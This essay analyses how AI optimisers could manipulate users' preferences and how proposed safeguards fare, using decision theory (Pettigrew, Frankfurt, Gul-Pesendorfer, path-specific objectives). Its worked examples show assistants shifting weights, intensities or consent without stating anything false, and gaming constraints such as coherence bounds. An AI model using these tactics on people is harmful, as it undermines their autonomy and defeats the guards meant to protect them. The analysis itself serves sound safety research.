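Combining the values of many selves looks like the problem of combining the preferences of many voters, where Kenneth Arrow proved a famous impossibility theorem. He asked for a method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking that meets three conditions:

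- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No individual's ranking always decides the outcome.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings.

Pettigrew replies that the theorem concerns rankings, whereas he combines numbers that also measure how strongly each self feels. Weighted averages can meet the numerical versions of all three conditions, provided that no self gets all the weight and the weights don't depend on what the selves value. The weights do depend on this if a person gives less weight to selves whose values seem foreign. Pettigrew isn't much troubled by this, because he finds the third condition implausible for selves anyway.

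The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher someone ranks it, is one way of combining rankings that breaks the third condition. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person ranks five jobs. The present self puts police officer first and librarian second, and both possible future selves put librarian first. With five points for a first place and one for a last, librarian averages 4.5 and police officer 4.25. If the present self came to rank librarian last, librarian's average would fall to 3 and police officer would win.

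Pettigrew calls this "preference-management". He doubts that a self could do it and doesn't count it as a strong objection. But an optimiser that can influence preferences could do it for the person. Pettigrew instead rejects the Borda count because rankings are a poor guide to how strongly people feel. Averages avoid that problem, but they also let an optimiser affect the result by changing how strongly a self feels without altering its ranking.

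In a related result, Philippe Mongin proved that a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values often can't respect their unanimous preferences and still have the preferences of a single expected-utility maximiser. Pettigrew avoids this result by using only the present self's beliefs.

Matthias Hild raised a problem that is harder to avoid. The group's choice can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose Maura and Noni can see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, and both value staying at home at 0. Maura would value a biography of the president at 3 and a modern political drama at −5, and she is 75% confident that the film is a biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% confident that it is a drama. Each expects a value of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going, so they should go if "seeing *Washington*" is treated as a single outcome. But if they average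 their values for each kind of film separately, both kinds are worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and they should stay at home.

Pettigrew shows that his own method can give conflicting answers in the same way. He responds that outcomes should be described in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about, so that adding further detail changes nothing. This rule is reasonable for someone reflecting on her own life, but few people could list everything their future selves might care about. If an optimiser wrote the list, it could choose the level of detail that favoured the option it was optimising for.

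### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks people have some obligations when they set their weights, though he regards these as closer to moral than to rational requirements. They should normally give every self some weight, since they are choosing on behalf of the whole person. A past self whose sacrifices now benefit them may deserve more, and so may a future self whom the decision will particularly affect. Beyond this they have a lot of freedom, and may give less weight to selves they hardly recognise as themselves or divide the weight as equally as they can.

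Pettigrew argues that people are at least sometimes allowed to give weight to what they used to want, though some philosophers, including Richard Brandt, have found this strange. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has recently lost all interest and now wants to study physics. Giving weight to past values may also appeal to a designer worried about manipulation, because an optimiser can't go back and change them, although it can still influence how much weight the present self gives them.

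Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that so much freedom leaves the theory with little practical guidance. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now but knows that once retired he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The averaging rule can recommend either choice, depending on the weights he gives his present and future selves. Pettigrew says Fernando may reasonably favour his present self, with whom he has more in common.

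Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity later. The same reasoning implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later self, whose values are better. Pettigrew's theory allows that too, so Burri doubts that it can offer much guidance. She still recommends the book because she doesn't believe decision theory can do much better. Someone building an optimiser has less reason to be satisfied, because something else will have to settle whatever the theory leaves open.

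Weights that favour whichever self is choosing can also bring back the money pump against Ruth, whose tastes in opera and jazz reverse between January and June. If she gives her present self a weight of 3/4, then in January the jazz ticket has a global value of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = $95 and the opera ticket one of $85. She refuses to pay the dealer's $15 for a swap in both January and June, but if he charges $5, she accepts both times. With equal weights, both tickets are always worth $90 and she never pays.

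Arif Ahmed has raised a related objection to Parfit's defence of caring less about some future selves than about one's present self. Pettigrew answers that being open to exploitation doesn't make a person irrational. That seems right about Ruth, but it does little to reassure a designer whose optimiser might exploit people as the dealer does.

### Raising the average by changing the person

Suppose an optimiser's target is the global utility of the person who became the happy parent, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The optimiser can influence how much they will love being a parent. If x is their later local utility for parenthood, adoption scores higher than staying child-free when

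3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × x > 12
6 + x/4 > 12
x > 24.

An induced utility above 24 is enough to reverse the verdict. Each further point of attachment adds a quarter of a point to the optimiser's score, so the optimiser has an incentive to go beyond 24.

It could influence the weights instead. Keep the original utilities, and let w be the weight on the later self. Adoption scores higher when

8(1 − w) + 128w > 12
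8 + 120w > 12
w > 4/120 = 1/30.

Someone who gives the later self a weight of 1/40 scores adoption at 11 and stays child-free. If an assistant brought up the joys of family life every evening until the weight rose to 1/25, adoption would score 12.8. The person would still prefer a child-free life by their local utilities, and the assistant would have said nothing false.

More generally, adoption scores higher whenever x is greater than 8 + 4/w. With a weight of 1/100 on the later self, this requires a utility above 408. A lower weight makes the reversal harder, but no positive weight prevents it if the optimiser can make people feel as strongly as it likes. Pettigrew's view that people should normally give every self some weight therefore leaves them open to this kind of manipulation.

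Weighting all selves equally creates another problem, because the changed selves may outnumber the original. If each step of Bob's life counts as a separate self, an optimiser that converts him early gives the converted selves most of the total weight. Converting him then scores highest, much as it did under the real-time objective.

If the person would have chosen the change anyway, there is a good case that this isn't exploitation, because the happy parent really does love the child and the average is right to count that. But Pettigrew's comparison with social choice assumes that the group already exists when the decision-maker combines its values. An optimiser that can choose which later self will exist can pick one that will favour its decision, like a government that admits only immigrants who will vote for it.

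### Four defences

A designer could try to limit intensity by normalising utilities, so that each self scores its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. If the only outcomes are the two lives, the happy parent's present self gives adoption 0 and the later self gives it 1. Adoption then has a global utility of 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.25, and staying child-free has a global utility of 1. The optimiser can no longer gain by making the attachment more intense, but it also can't bring about any change that the person currently ranks last, however good the change would be. Worse, normalising removes the information that made averaging better than approval. The unhappy parent ranks parenthood first at every time, so for that person adoption scores 1 and staying child-free scores 0.

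Including more outcomes would make these verdicts less extreme, but Pettigrew objects to the rule itself, because imagining ever more horrible lives lowers the bottom of the scale and so raises the score of everything else. For example, if the worst life someone can imagine is worth 0 and the best 20, a life worth 12 scores 0.6. If an optimiser then describes to them a life worth −20, the life worth 12 scores (12 + 20)/40 = 0.8.

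Pettigrew allows a person to give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. For example, someone who now thinks eating meat is deeply wrong can ignore a past self who enjoyed it. This might protect Bob, if he finds conspiracy theorists' values abhorrent. But an optimiser rarely needs to produce abhorrent values, because people can become attached to many harmless things that are easy to supply. The rule could also prevent moral growth, since a bigot may find tolerance abhorrent.

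Discounting selves one doesn't identify with reduces what an optimiser gains from sudden conversions. If the happy parent had a weight of 1/100, adoption would score only 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 128 = 9.2. But an optimiser could move in small steps, so that each self identified with the next. It could also talk about the future parent until that self seemed familiar. And some people have good reason to care about a self they barely recognise, as Fernanda does and as a pupil who dreads mathematics might.

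The most direct defence is to give no weight to selves the optimiser created. The happy parent's later utility would then not count, so adoption would score 8 and staying child-free 12. But the unhappy parent's later utility wouldn't count either. For that person, adoption would score 128 and staying child-free 120, so the optimiser would push them into a life they came to value very little. Scoring by initial preferences, which left Derek at his poetry, has the same drawback.

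A designer could let these selves lower the score of a change but never raise it. The happy parent's adoption would then score 8 and the unhappy parent's 99, so the optimiser would recommend neither. This is the best of the four defences, but the optimiser would still gain by silencing complaints. The unhappy parent's adoption scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × x, where x is their later utility, which exceeds 120 when x is above 96. The optimiser could raise x by finding good childcare, or by wearing the parent down until they stopped wanting anything else. The rule would also forbid changes that people oppose beforehand but would rightly welcome afterwards. To apply it, the designer would need a way to tell which selves the optimiser had made.

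### Weights that nobody has set

These calculations all assume that the person has weights. Pettigrew points out that many people have never considered how much their future selves should count, even when they are deciding how much to pay into a pension. They have local utilities but no global ones yet. He concludes that a nudge is then legitimate only if there is strong evidence that the person would set weights favouring it both before and after being nudged. If someone would have set weights that favoured staying child-free, a government may not nudge them towards adoption, however happy they would be as a parent.

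The evidence could come from what people say about their future selves and from what they and others have chosen before. If someone says they don't recognise themselves in the parent they would become, they will probably give that future self little weight. Most of this evidence would be statistical. Pettigrew defends using it on the grounds that we can predict that nearly everybody would choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain and still accept that they choose freely.

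Paul objects to deciding by statistics, which Pettigrew reports as a worry about authenticity. The objection would apply even more strongly to an optimiser's prediction of a person's weights, because the weights are supposed to express how much that person's other selves matter to them.

There also may not always be a single answer to predict. Someone might give a future self a weight of 1/40 after an evening with friends who have no children and 1/25 after an afternoon with a newborn niece. In the happy parent's case, the first weight favours staying child-free and the second favours adopting. Pettigrew's condition does restrict a government that has to guess what people would say, but an assistant that can choose when to raise the subject has much more control over the answer.

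## Meta-preferences: preferences about how one's preferences change

Many people have firm views about what sort of person they want to become and what they would let others do to them in the process, though few have decided how much their future selves should count. Giang wishes he cared more for frivolity, and Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Such meta-preferences are an attractive basis for a guard against manipulation because they are the person's own and are about how preferences change, which is what the guard has to assess.

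Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that any solution to manipulation by these systems must take into account users' preferences about how their preferences change. Recommender systems often change people's tastes while learning them, and some of the changes are welcome. If someone asks a music service to help him enjoy opera, leaving his tastes unchanged would serve him badly. But giving the same taste to someone who had never asked for it would need some other justification.

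### Wanting to want

The standard vocabulary comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. A person's "will" is the first-order desire that moves them to act, and a "second-order volition" is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be their will.

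To show the difference, Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, so he might sensibly lock it away before the craving arrives. An optimiser that had recorded only that he wanted to want the drug might give him both the craving and the drug.

Frankfurt illustrates the importance of volitions with two addicts. One hates his craving and struggles against it, but always fails. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on. Young children are wantons, and adults can be wanton some of the time. In those cases, there are no meta-preferences for a guard to check. Hardly anyone has a considered view about how much they ought to enjoy short videos, so an optimiser may be able to change such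 tastes without violating most people's meta-preferences.

On Frankfurt's account, people have free will when they have the will they want. This would be an exploitable target for an optimiser, which could bring a person's will and the will they want into agreement by changing either one. It could rid the unwilling addict of his craving or get him to stop minding it. Frankfurt adds that people may feel a lack of freedom if they realise that the agreement is only a happy chance and not their own doing. But that depends on how the agreement came about, which the addict's final desires don't show.

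### Rankings of rankings

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, preferences rank propositions. In 1974 he proposed treating a preference as a proposition that can itself be ranked. If "S pref A" means that a person prefers smoking to abstaining, then S pref A is true of a reluctant smoker, but so is (A pref S) pref (S pref A), meaning that the smoker would rather prefer abstaining.

A rational person can prefer to lose a preference she now has. Suppose a smoker values abstaining without a craving at 10, smoking with a craving at 5, and abstaining with a craving at 2. While the craving lasts, she does best to smoke, but she would do better still without it. One objection is that she should want to keep her preference for smoking, because losing it would lead her to abstain, which she ranks below smoking. But if she lost the craving too, she would be abstaining without a craving, which she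 ranks above smoking with one. These values are coherent, although they make her preference for smoking depend on the craving.

Also in the 1970s, Amartya Sen proposed "meta-rankings", which rank whole preference orderings. For example, three options can be ordered in six ways, ignoring ties, and a meta-ranking ranks these six orderings by how good each would be to have. It may leave some pairs of orderings unranked. Sen used the idea to describe people who act on a selfish ordering but think a more generous one is better.

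The economist David George applied similar ideas to markets. A firm pays nothing for giving its customers a craving they would rather not have, much as a factory may pay nothing for its smoke. George called the result "preference pollution". Competition does not necessarily reduce it, because customers who wish they didn't have the craving still buy the product.

### The destination and the route

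Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what one's preferences are from "preference-change preferences", which concern how they form. The smoker who would like to lose her craving, but not through hypnosis, has both kinds. Suppose she ranks three possible futures, best first:

1. She gives up gradually and no longer wants cigarettes.
2. She goes on wanting them.
3. A hypnotist removes the desire.

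A person may prefer not wanting cigarettes to wanting them if the change comes about by one route, but have the opposite preference if it comes about by another. A ranking of preferences alone can't represent this, because it would have to place "not wanting cigarettes" both above and below "wanting cigarettes". A guard against manipulation therefore needs her ranking of pairs, each consisting of a set of preferences and a route to it.

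Some objections to ways of changing preferences are common enough to write into law. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. But people can object only to methods they have thought of, and an optimiser searching for methods may find others. The smoker who has a view about hypnosis probably has none about an assistant that changes the subject whenever she mentions giving up.

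### Paying for fewer options

Economists have tried to infer meta-preferences from people's choices. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, for example, separates preferences that people identify with from those they don't. *Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it. This definition makes the idea easier to test, but it doesn't fit the physician, who wants to feel the craving without behaving as if he had it.

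The best-known model is one that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001. It describes preferences over menus, which are sets of options from which the person will choose later. In standard theory, an extra option never makes a menu worse, since the person can ignore it. Someone who fears temptation may disagree. Gul and Pesendorfer's central axiom, set betweenness, allows for this. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu containing everything in both lies between them:

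A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Together with some standard axioms, this implies that the value of a menu is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the options in A. Here u measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. Choosing something less tempting than the most tempting option has a cost in self-control, which is the difference between their values of v.

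Suppose Alice's values are u = 10 and v = 0 for salad, and u = 4 and v = 5 for cake. A menu with only salad is worth 10, and a menu with only cake is worth 4 + 5 − 5 = 4. With both available, she chooses salad, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 5, but having to resist the cake reduces the menu's value from 10 to 5. She would give up as much as 5 points to have the cake taken away.

This makes her request to the assistant precise, but an optimiser could exploit it. If the cake's temptation value rose from 5 to 8, she would give in, and the full menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4. She would then give up as much as 6 points for the salad-only menu. So a company that sold restrictions on its own products would gain by making those products harder to resist.

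### Choosing a worldview

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, Alice can't choose what tempts her. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people can choose a "worldview" that shapes how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight they give to their current worldview and how much to the one they expect to have.

Let α be the current worldview, a number from 0 to 1, and let z(α′) be the action that would look best under a new worldview α′. Bernheim and colleagues analyse a person who picks the α′ that maximises

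(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′)),

where λ is the weight on the current worldview.

Suppose Ines is choosing between a demanding job and an easy one. Under worldview 1, which prizes achievement, the demanding job is worth 10 and the easy one 2. Under worldview 0, which prizes leisure, they are worth 0 and 6. Ines currently gives worldview 1 a weight of 0.2 and worldview 0 a weight of 0.8, so she values the demanding job at 2 and the easy one at 5.2. If λ, the weight on her current preferences, is 0.5, adopting worldview 1 scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while adopting worldview 0 scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 5.6. She therefore adopts worldview 1 and takes the demanding job, even though she currently prefers the easy one. If λ is 0.75, the scores are 4 and 5.4, so she adopts worldview 0 and takes the easy job.

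Bernheim and colleagues prove that the solution is always an extreme, 0 or 1. This makes sense because once Ines has settled on a job, she will enjoy it most if she judges it entirely by the standard that favours it. With λ at 0, she would adopt whichever worldview was easiest to satisfy, which is what the adviser wanted for the student who feared rejection.

The formula has the same structure as Pettigrew's average over selves and is open to similar interference. A career coach paid to fill demanding jobs could get Ines to choose one without praising it. Persuading her to be more flexible, so that λ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, would be enough.

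### The nobleman's promise

In Parfit's original story, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian nobleman wants to bind his later self to his present ideals. He will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks her to consent as only a corrupted later self.

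In middle age he does ask, and he says he releases her from the promise. Ordinarily, a later instruction overrides an earlier one. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit allows an exception when a person's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold. But the older nobleman may be thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that the wife can still consider herself bound, because she made the promise to the young man she married, and that younger self no longer exists and so cannot release her.

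Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same reasoning undermines the document. If the older self is too separate from the younger one to cancel his promise, then the younger self is also too separate to sign away the older one's inheritance. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by the promise, or even by her marriage vows.

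Beck's first point seems right, and it matters for anyone who would give an AI assistant the wife's role. The young man could make the same promise, in the same words, in three cases where its effects would differ. If the older man changed his mind because of a banker's assistant that earned more by keeping him rich, the promise would protect him well against manipulation. If he simply learned more about how land reform had gone elsewhere, it would stop him from acting on what he had learned. And if a political group's recommender had planted his socialism, the promise would protect the planted preference.

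Alice's request is easier to honour because it mostly resembles the smoker's. She wanted protection from passing temptation, and in a calm moment she would have repeated the instruction. Her assistant's most effective move was therefore to change how she felt in calm moments.

### Five constraints on an AI system

Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences to constrain which policies an AI system may use as it tries to improve its estimate of how well a person's life is going. They write θₜ for the person's preferences at time t, which have four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A trajectory τ is the whole history, up to a final time T, of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, and the system's actions.

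Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. If D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) measures how much they disagree about what to do in situation sₜ, the constraint is

J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh,

where γ is at most 1 and can discount distant conflict, and ε_coh is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support a family but takes on so much work that the family suffers. They would have this person revise the practical goal to fit the deeper commitment. But the formula counts only the amount of disagreement, and either side could give way.

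Suppose Alice's cravings and her wish to be healthy disagree by 0.6 a day, and that γ is 1. If the assistant encouraged her, the disagreement would stay at 0.6 for five days of struggle and then fall to 0.1, for a ten-day total of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.5. If the assistant instead soothed away her concern for her health on the first day, the disagreement would fall to 0.1 from the second day, for a total of 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5. Under a tolerance of 2, the assistant could soothe away her concern but not encourage her.

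Reflective endorsement limits later regret:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl is high if the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The person makes this judgement from θ_T, the final preference state, which the system helped to produce, so a fully converted Bob would report no regret. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when the person gives it, and mention averaging over a period instead. That would help if the system's influence wore off during the period, but not if it continued.

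Epistemic integrity is the most promising of the five. For every belief b that influences the person's preferences, the expected error must not grow from one step to the next:

E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ),

where ℰ measures error against a suitable standard of evidence. Clara's case shows how this could work. All ten tenants' reports would support a probability of 0.308 that the flat is sound, and she starts at 0.5, so her error is 0.192. The assistant's first favourable report takes her to 0.6 and her error to 0.292, which violates the constraint. If the assistant had to draw a report at random from the pile, she would move to 0.6 with probability 0.4 or to 0.4 with probability 0.6. Her expected error would be 0.4 × 0.292 + 0.6 × 0.092 = 0.172, so this would be allowed.

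The constraint can therefore distinguish selected evidence from a random sample, which no rule about Clara's own attitudes could do. It does this with an external standard, which someone has to set. Kanwal and Tran also apply it only to factual error. If Alice's assistant changed the subject whenever she mentioned her health, she might stop caring about her beliefs about cake even though they stayed as accurate as ever.

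One of the remaining two constraints limits how far and how fast the system may shift a person's preferences. The other requires the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want, which conflicts with the menu model, in which Alice would pay to have an option removed.

Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints meta-preferences, but designers choose them, and a given user may not share them. Some people distrust inner harmony and would rather stay conflicted about religion than have software settle the matter. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their list is the only correct one. But the smoker's objection to hypnosis was supposed to count because it was her own, and that reason doesn't apply to a constraint the user doesn't share.

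### Who speaks for the person?

Even if a designer consults a person's meta-preferences, it isn't obvious why these should outrank the desires they are about. Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), objects that second-order volitions are only desires too, so adding them to a conflict increases "the number of contenders". A person could also be a wanton about these volitions, not caring which of them won. Appealing to third-order desires would raise the same question.

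Frankfurt foresaw the regress and thought a person could end it without being arbitrary, because a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thinks this is either arbitrary or an admission that the commitment, not the level of the desire, ends the regress. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

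Watson would look instead to what people value, meaning the principles and ends they would defend when calm and not deceiving themselves. He accepts that upbringing can produce attitudes that only resemble values. A woman may recoil from divorce because of how her parents raised her, even though she sees no good reason to stay married. The same can be true of a meta-preference. Someone from a puritanical home may wish to be rid of healthy desires, and it would be a mistake to treat that wish as the authentic self just because it is second-order. Franklin and colleagues sensibly say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, but they don't say how to weigh the two.

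The regress also matters in practice. If an optimiser may change someone's desires only as their second-order preferences permit, nothing protects the second-order preferences. Third-order preferences could protect them but would themselves be unprotected, and few people have fourth-order preferences. A person could try to cover every level at once with a rule such as "Nobody may change any of my preferences, including this one, without asking me." This ends the regress but doesn't specify which version of the person the optimiser has to ask, or when.

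### Getting permission first

An optimiser that needs people's permission to change their preferences has an incentive to make them more willing to give it. Alice's assistant could spend a month praising open-mindedness, and then ask whether she would like to become more relaxed about food. She would sincerely consent to the second change. The assistant would not need to deceive her, and in another setting most people would call its praise of open-mindedness good advice.

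Asking people what they prefer can itself influence them, because their answers depend partly on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options, as Kanwal and Tran point out. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people would trust an AI more if it followed the preference they consider ideal. That may be true, but their participants were not always consistent about kidney allocation, and deciding what kind of person to be is no easier.

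A designer could record people's meta-preferences before the optimiser has any contact with them, and refuse to update the record. The optimiser could not then alter the record, though it might still find ways to satisfy its wording without respecting its intent. But people who later honestly changed their minds couldn't change the record either, just as the nobleman's later self can't get his land back. Updating the record only when the person asks would let the optimiser alter it indirectly, since it can influence what people ask for.

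### Three small steps

Even if an optimiser never touches anyone's meta-preferences directly, it can use the fact that they change along with everything else. Leo plays chess on his phone now and then, and would like to care about it slightly more. The app can deepen his interest one stage at a time, from casual (0) to keen (1), devoted (2) and consumed (3). Suppose that at stage i he gives a value of

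2(j − i) − (j − i)²

to ending up at stage j. At every stage, he would most like to be one stage further on.

| Leo now | Value of being casual | Value of being keen | Value of being devoted | Value of being consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Keen | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Devoted | −8 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Consumed | −15 | −8 | −3 | 0 |

The app asks before each step, and Leo agrees each time because the step raises the value from 0 to 1. After three steps, chess has taken over his life. The casual Leo would have refused this outcome because he valued it at −3. The consumed Leo has no regrets and would hate to go back, so the result also passes the test of reflective endorsement. His preferences have not cycled, so von Weizsäcker's conditions for ruling out cycles would not help him.

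One remedy is to require every earlier self to approve every step. The step from casual to keen is still allowed. The keen Leo approves the next step, to devoted, because being devoted is worth 1 to him. But the casual Leo vetoes it because it would lower the value from 1 to 0 for him, so Leo stops at keen.

The same stages could describe a woman whose family taught her to despise outsiders. At stage 0 she wouldn't mind getting to know one or two of them. At stage 3 she marries one, which would have appalled her at the start. If her values follow the same formula, the same veto stops her at stage 1 for the rest of her life. Her earliest self, which knew the least, would control how far she could grow. Letting vetoes expire after five years would eventually free her, but an app could also wait five years for Leo's to expire.

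A more modest rule would require the app to disclose, before the first step, where it expects the steps to lead. The casual Leo would then be choosing between 0 and −3, and he would decline. Later selves could still change in ways that nobody had planned. But the rule depends on an honest forecast from the party seeking consent. The woman at stage 0 might also decline if she were told about the wedding in advance.

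### What a better version of the person would want

According to full-information theories, what is good for people depends on what they would want if they knew everything relevant and reasoned well. In Peter Railton's version, it depends on what this idealised self would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

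In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", a powerful AI would aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and people's wishes would also determine how the extrapolation should be done.

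An ideal self has real advantages over the other candidates. It can approve of growth that the present self resists. And if the extrapolation starts from the person as they were before the optimiser met them, the optimiser can't influence the answer, just as it couldn't change what would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on. (If it starts from the person as they are today, the optimiser can change the starting point.)

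But somebody has to decide which conditions count as ideal. They usually include full information, calm and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their truest preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If we consult people's meta-preferences to decide how to idealise them, we face the same difficulties about authority and influence again.

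The order in which people reflect on things may also affect how their fundamental preferences change, whereas Clara would have reached the same final belief whichever of the ten reports she read first. David Sobel and Connie Rosati have questioned whether a single self could take in everything that full-information theories require, partly because what people learn or live through first affects how they respond to what comes next.

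Suppose Rosa is deciding whether to move home to care for her father. She gives duty a weight of 0.5, and will go if that weight ends up above 0.5. A memoir about devotion would move her weight halfway to 1, and a novel about escape would move it halfway to 0. If she reads the memoir first, her weight goes to 0.75 and then 0.375, and she stays where she is. If she reads the same books in the opposite order, it goes to 0.25 and then 0.625, and she moves home. Rereading them in turn wouldn't settle the question, because her weight would end up alternating between about 2/3 after the memoir and 1/3 after the novel.

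A defender could count only the conclusions that Rosa would reach whatever order she read the books in, much as Yudkowsky relies on wishes that agree. This restriction is reasonable and would probably still condemn the most blatant manipulation. But ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, and on the question she asked, just two of them lead to opposite answers. An optimiser told to follow her ideal self could bring about either answer by choosing her next book.

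## Limits on influence measured against a baseline

It is hard to help Rosa because nobody can say how much duty ought to matter to her. A designer could try to avoid that question by limiting how far the system moves her preferences from where they would have ended up without it. The designer would need to predict how she would have changed anyway, but would not have to decide whether her new preferences were better or worse than her old ones.

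### Where preferences would have gone anyway

Carroll and colleagues define this comparison precisely using an inaction policy, written π_noop, which does nothing at every step. People's preferences can still change under it, because they grow older, make friends and think things over. The sequence (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁) represents a person's condition at each step up to the horizon H. The natural reward evolution, which serves as the inaction baseline, is the probability of each possible sequence under π_noop. A policy influences the person if it makes any of these sequences more or less likely than under π_noop.

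Influence in this sense need not be deliberate or harmful. A good teacher influences her pupils, and so does a chatbot whose passing remark puts someone off cycling. Bob's baseline is that he is certain to keep his original preferences if the system never shows him conspiracy theories.

### Scoring by the preferences people would have had

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then under inaction. The system maximises the expected value of

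Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

When people would have changed by themselves, this improves on scoring by initial preferences. The therapy chatbot, for example, would eventually stop earning points for reinforcing its user's unhealthy thoughts.

The objective also protects Bob. The converted Bob's scores get a weight of zero, so showing him the theories scores −100 at every step and doing nothing scores 10. But this result depends on Bob having no chance of finding the theories by himself. Suppose he had a 40% chance of being a believer at some later step if left alone. Showing him the theories at that step would score 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−100) = −20, and doing nothing would score 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34. The system would show him the theories, although he would probably never have become a believer on his own.

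Derek fares badly even when the prediction is certain. If left alone, he would keep longing to be a poet, so the system pushes him into poetry, as it would under initial scoring.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt had already proposed a more general version of this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to specify what it should be like, and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designer chooses a default action and predicts how the delicate part would develop after it. The system then scores every other action as if the delicate part would develop the same way.

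In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is blocking it. An ordinary optimiser would push the person into a river to get past. Under the path-specific objective, the robot scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

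The objective removes the robot's incentive to barge, but the robot could still knock someone over by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which requires that unintended influence be unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but can survive being used as a mallet.

People's tastes may change easily. In a simulated recommender system where users grew more interested in whatever they saw, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the material someone with a certain worldview finds most interesting might happen to radicalise them, so a recommender could radicalise its users with no incentive to do so.

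*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later tied this approach to a formal definition of intention. It proves that, under this definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. If every such path through Bob's beliefs were cut, the system could not intend to convert him. That may matter when assigning blame, but the system could still convert him unintentionally.

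### Forbidding any departure

A stricter objective limits the effects themselves. The system maximises real-time reward but may choose only policies for which

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

The system can no longer gain from Bob's conversion, and its best remaining policy is to do nothing, which also means leaving Derek alone. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective. It would be hard for a real assistant to comply with the constraint at all, because almost any conversation changes the probability of something.

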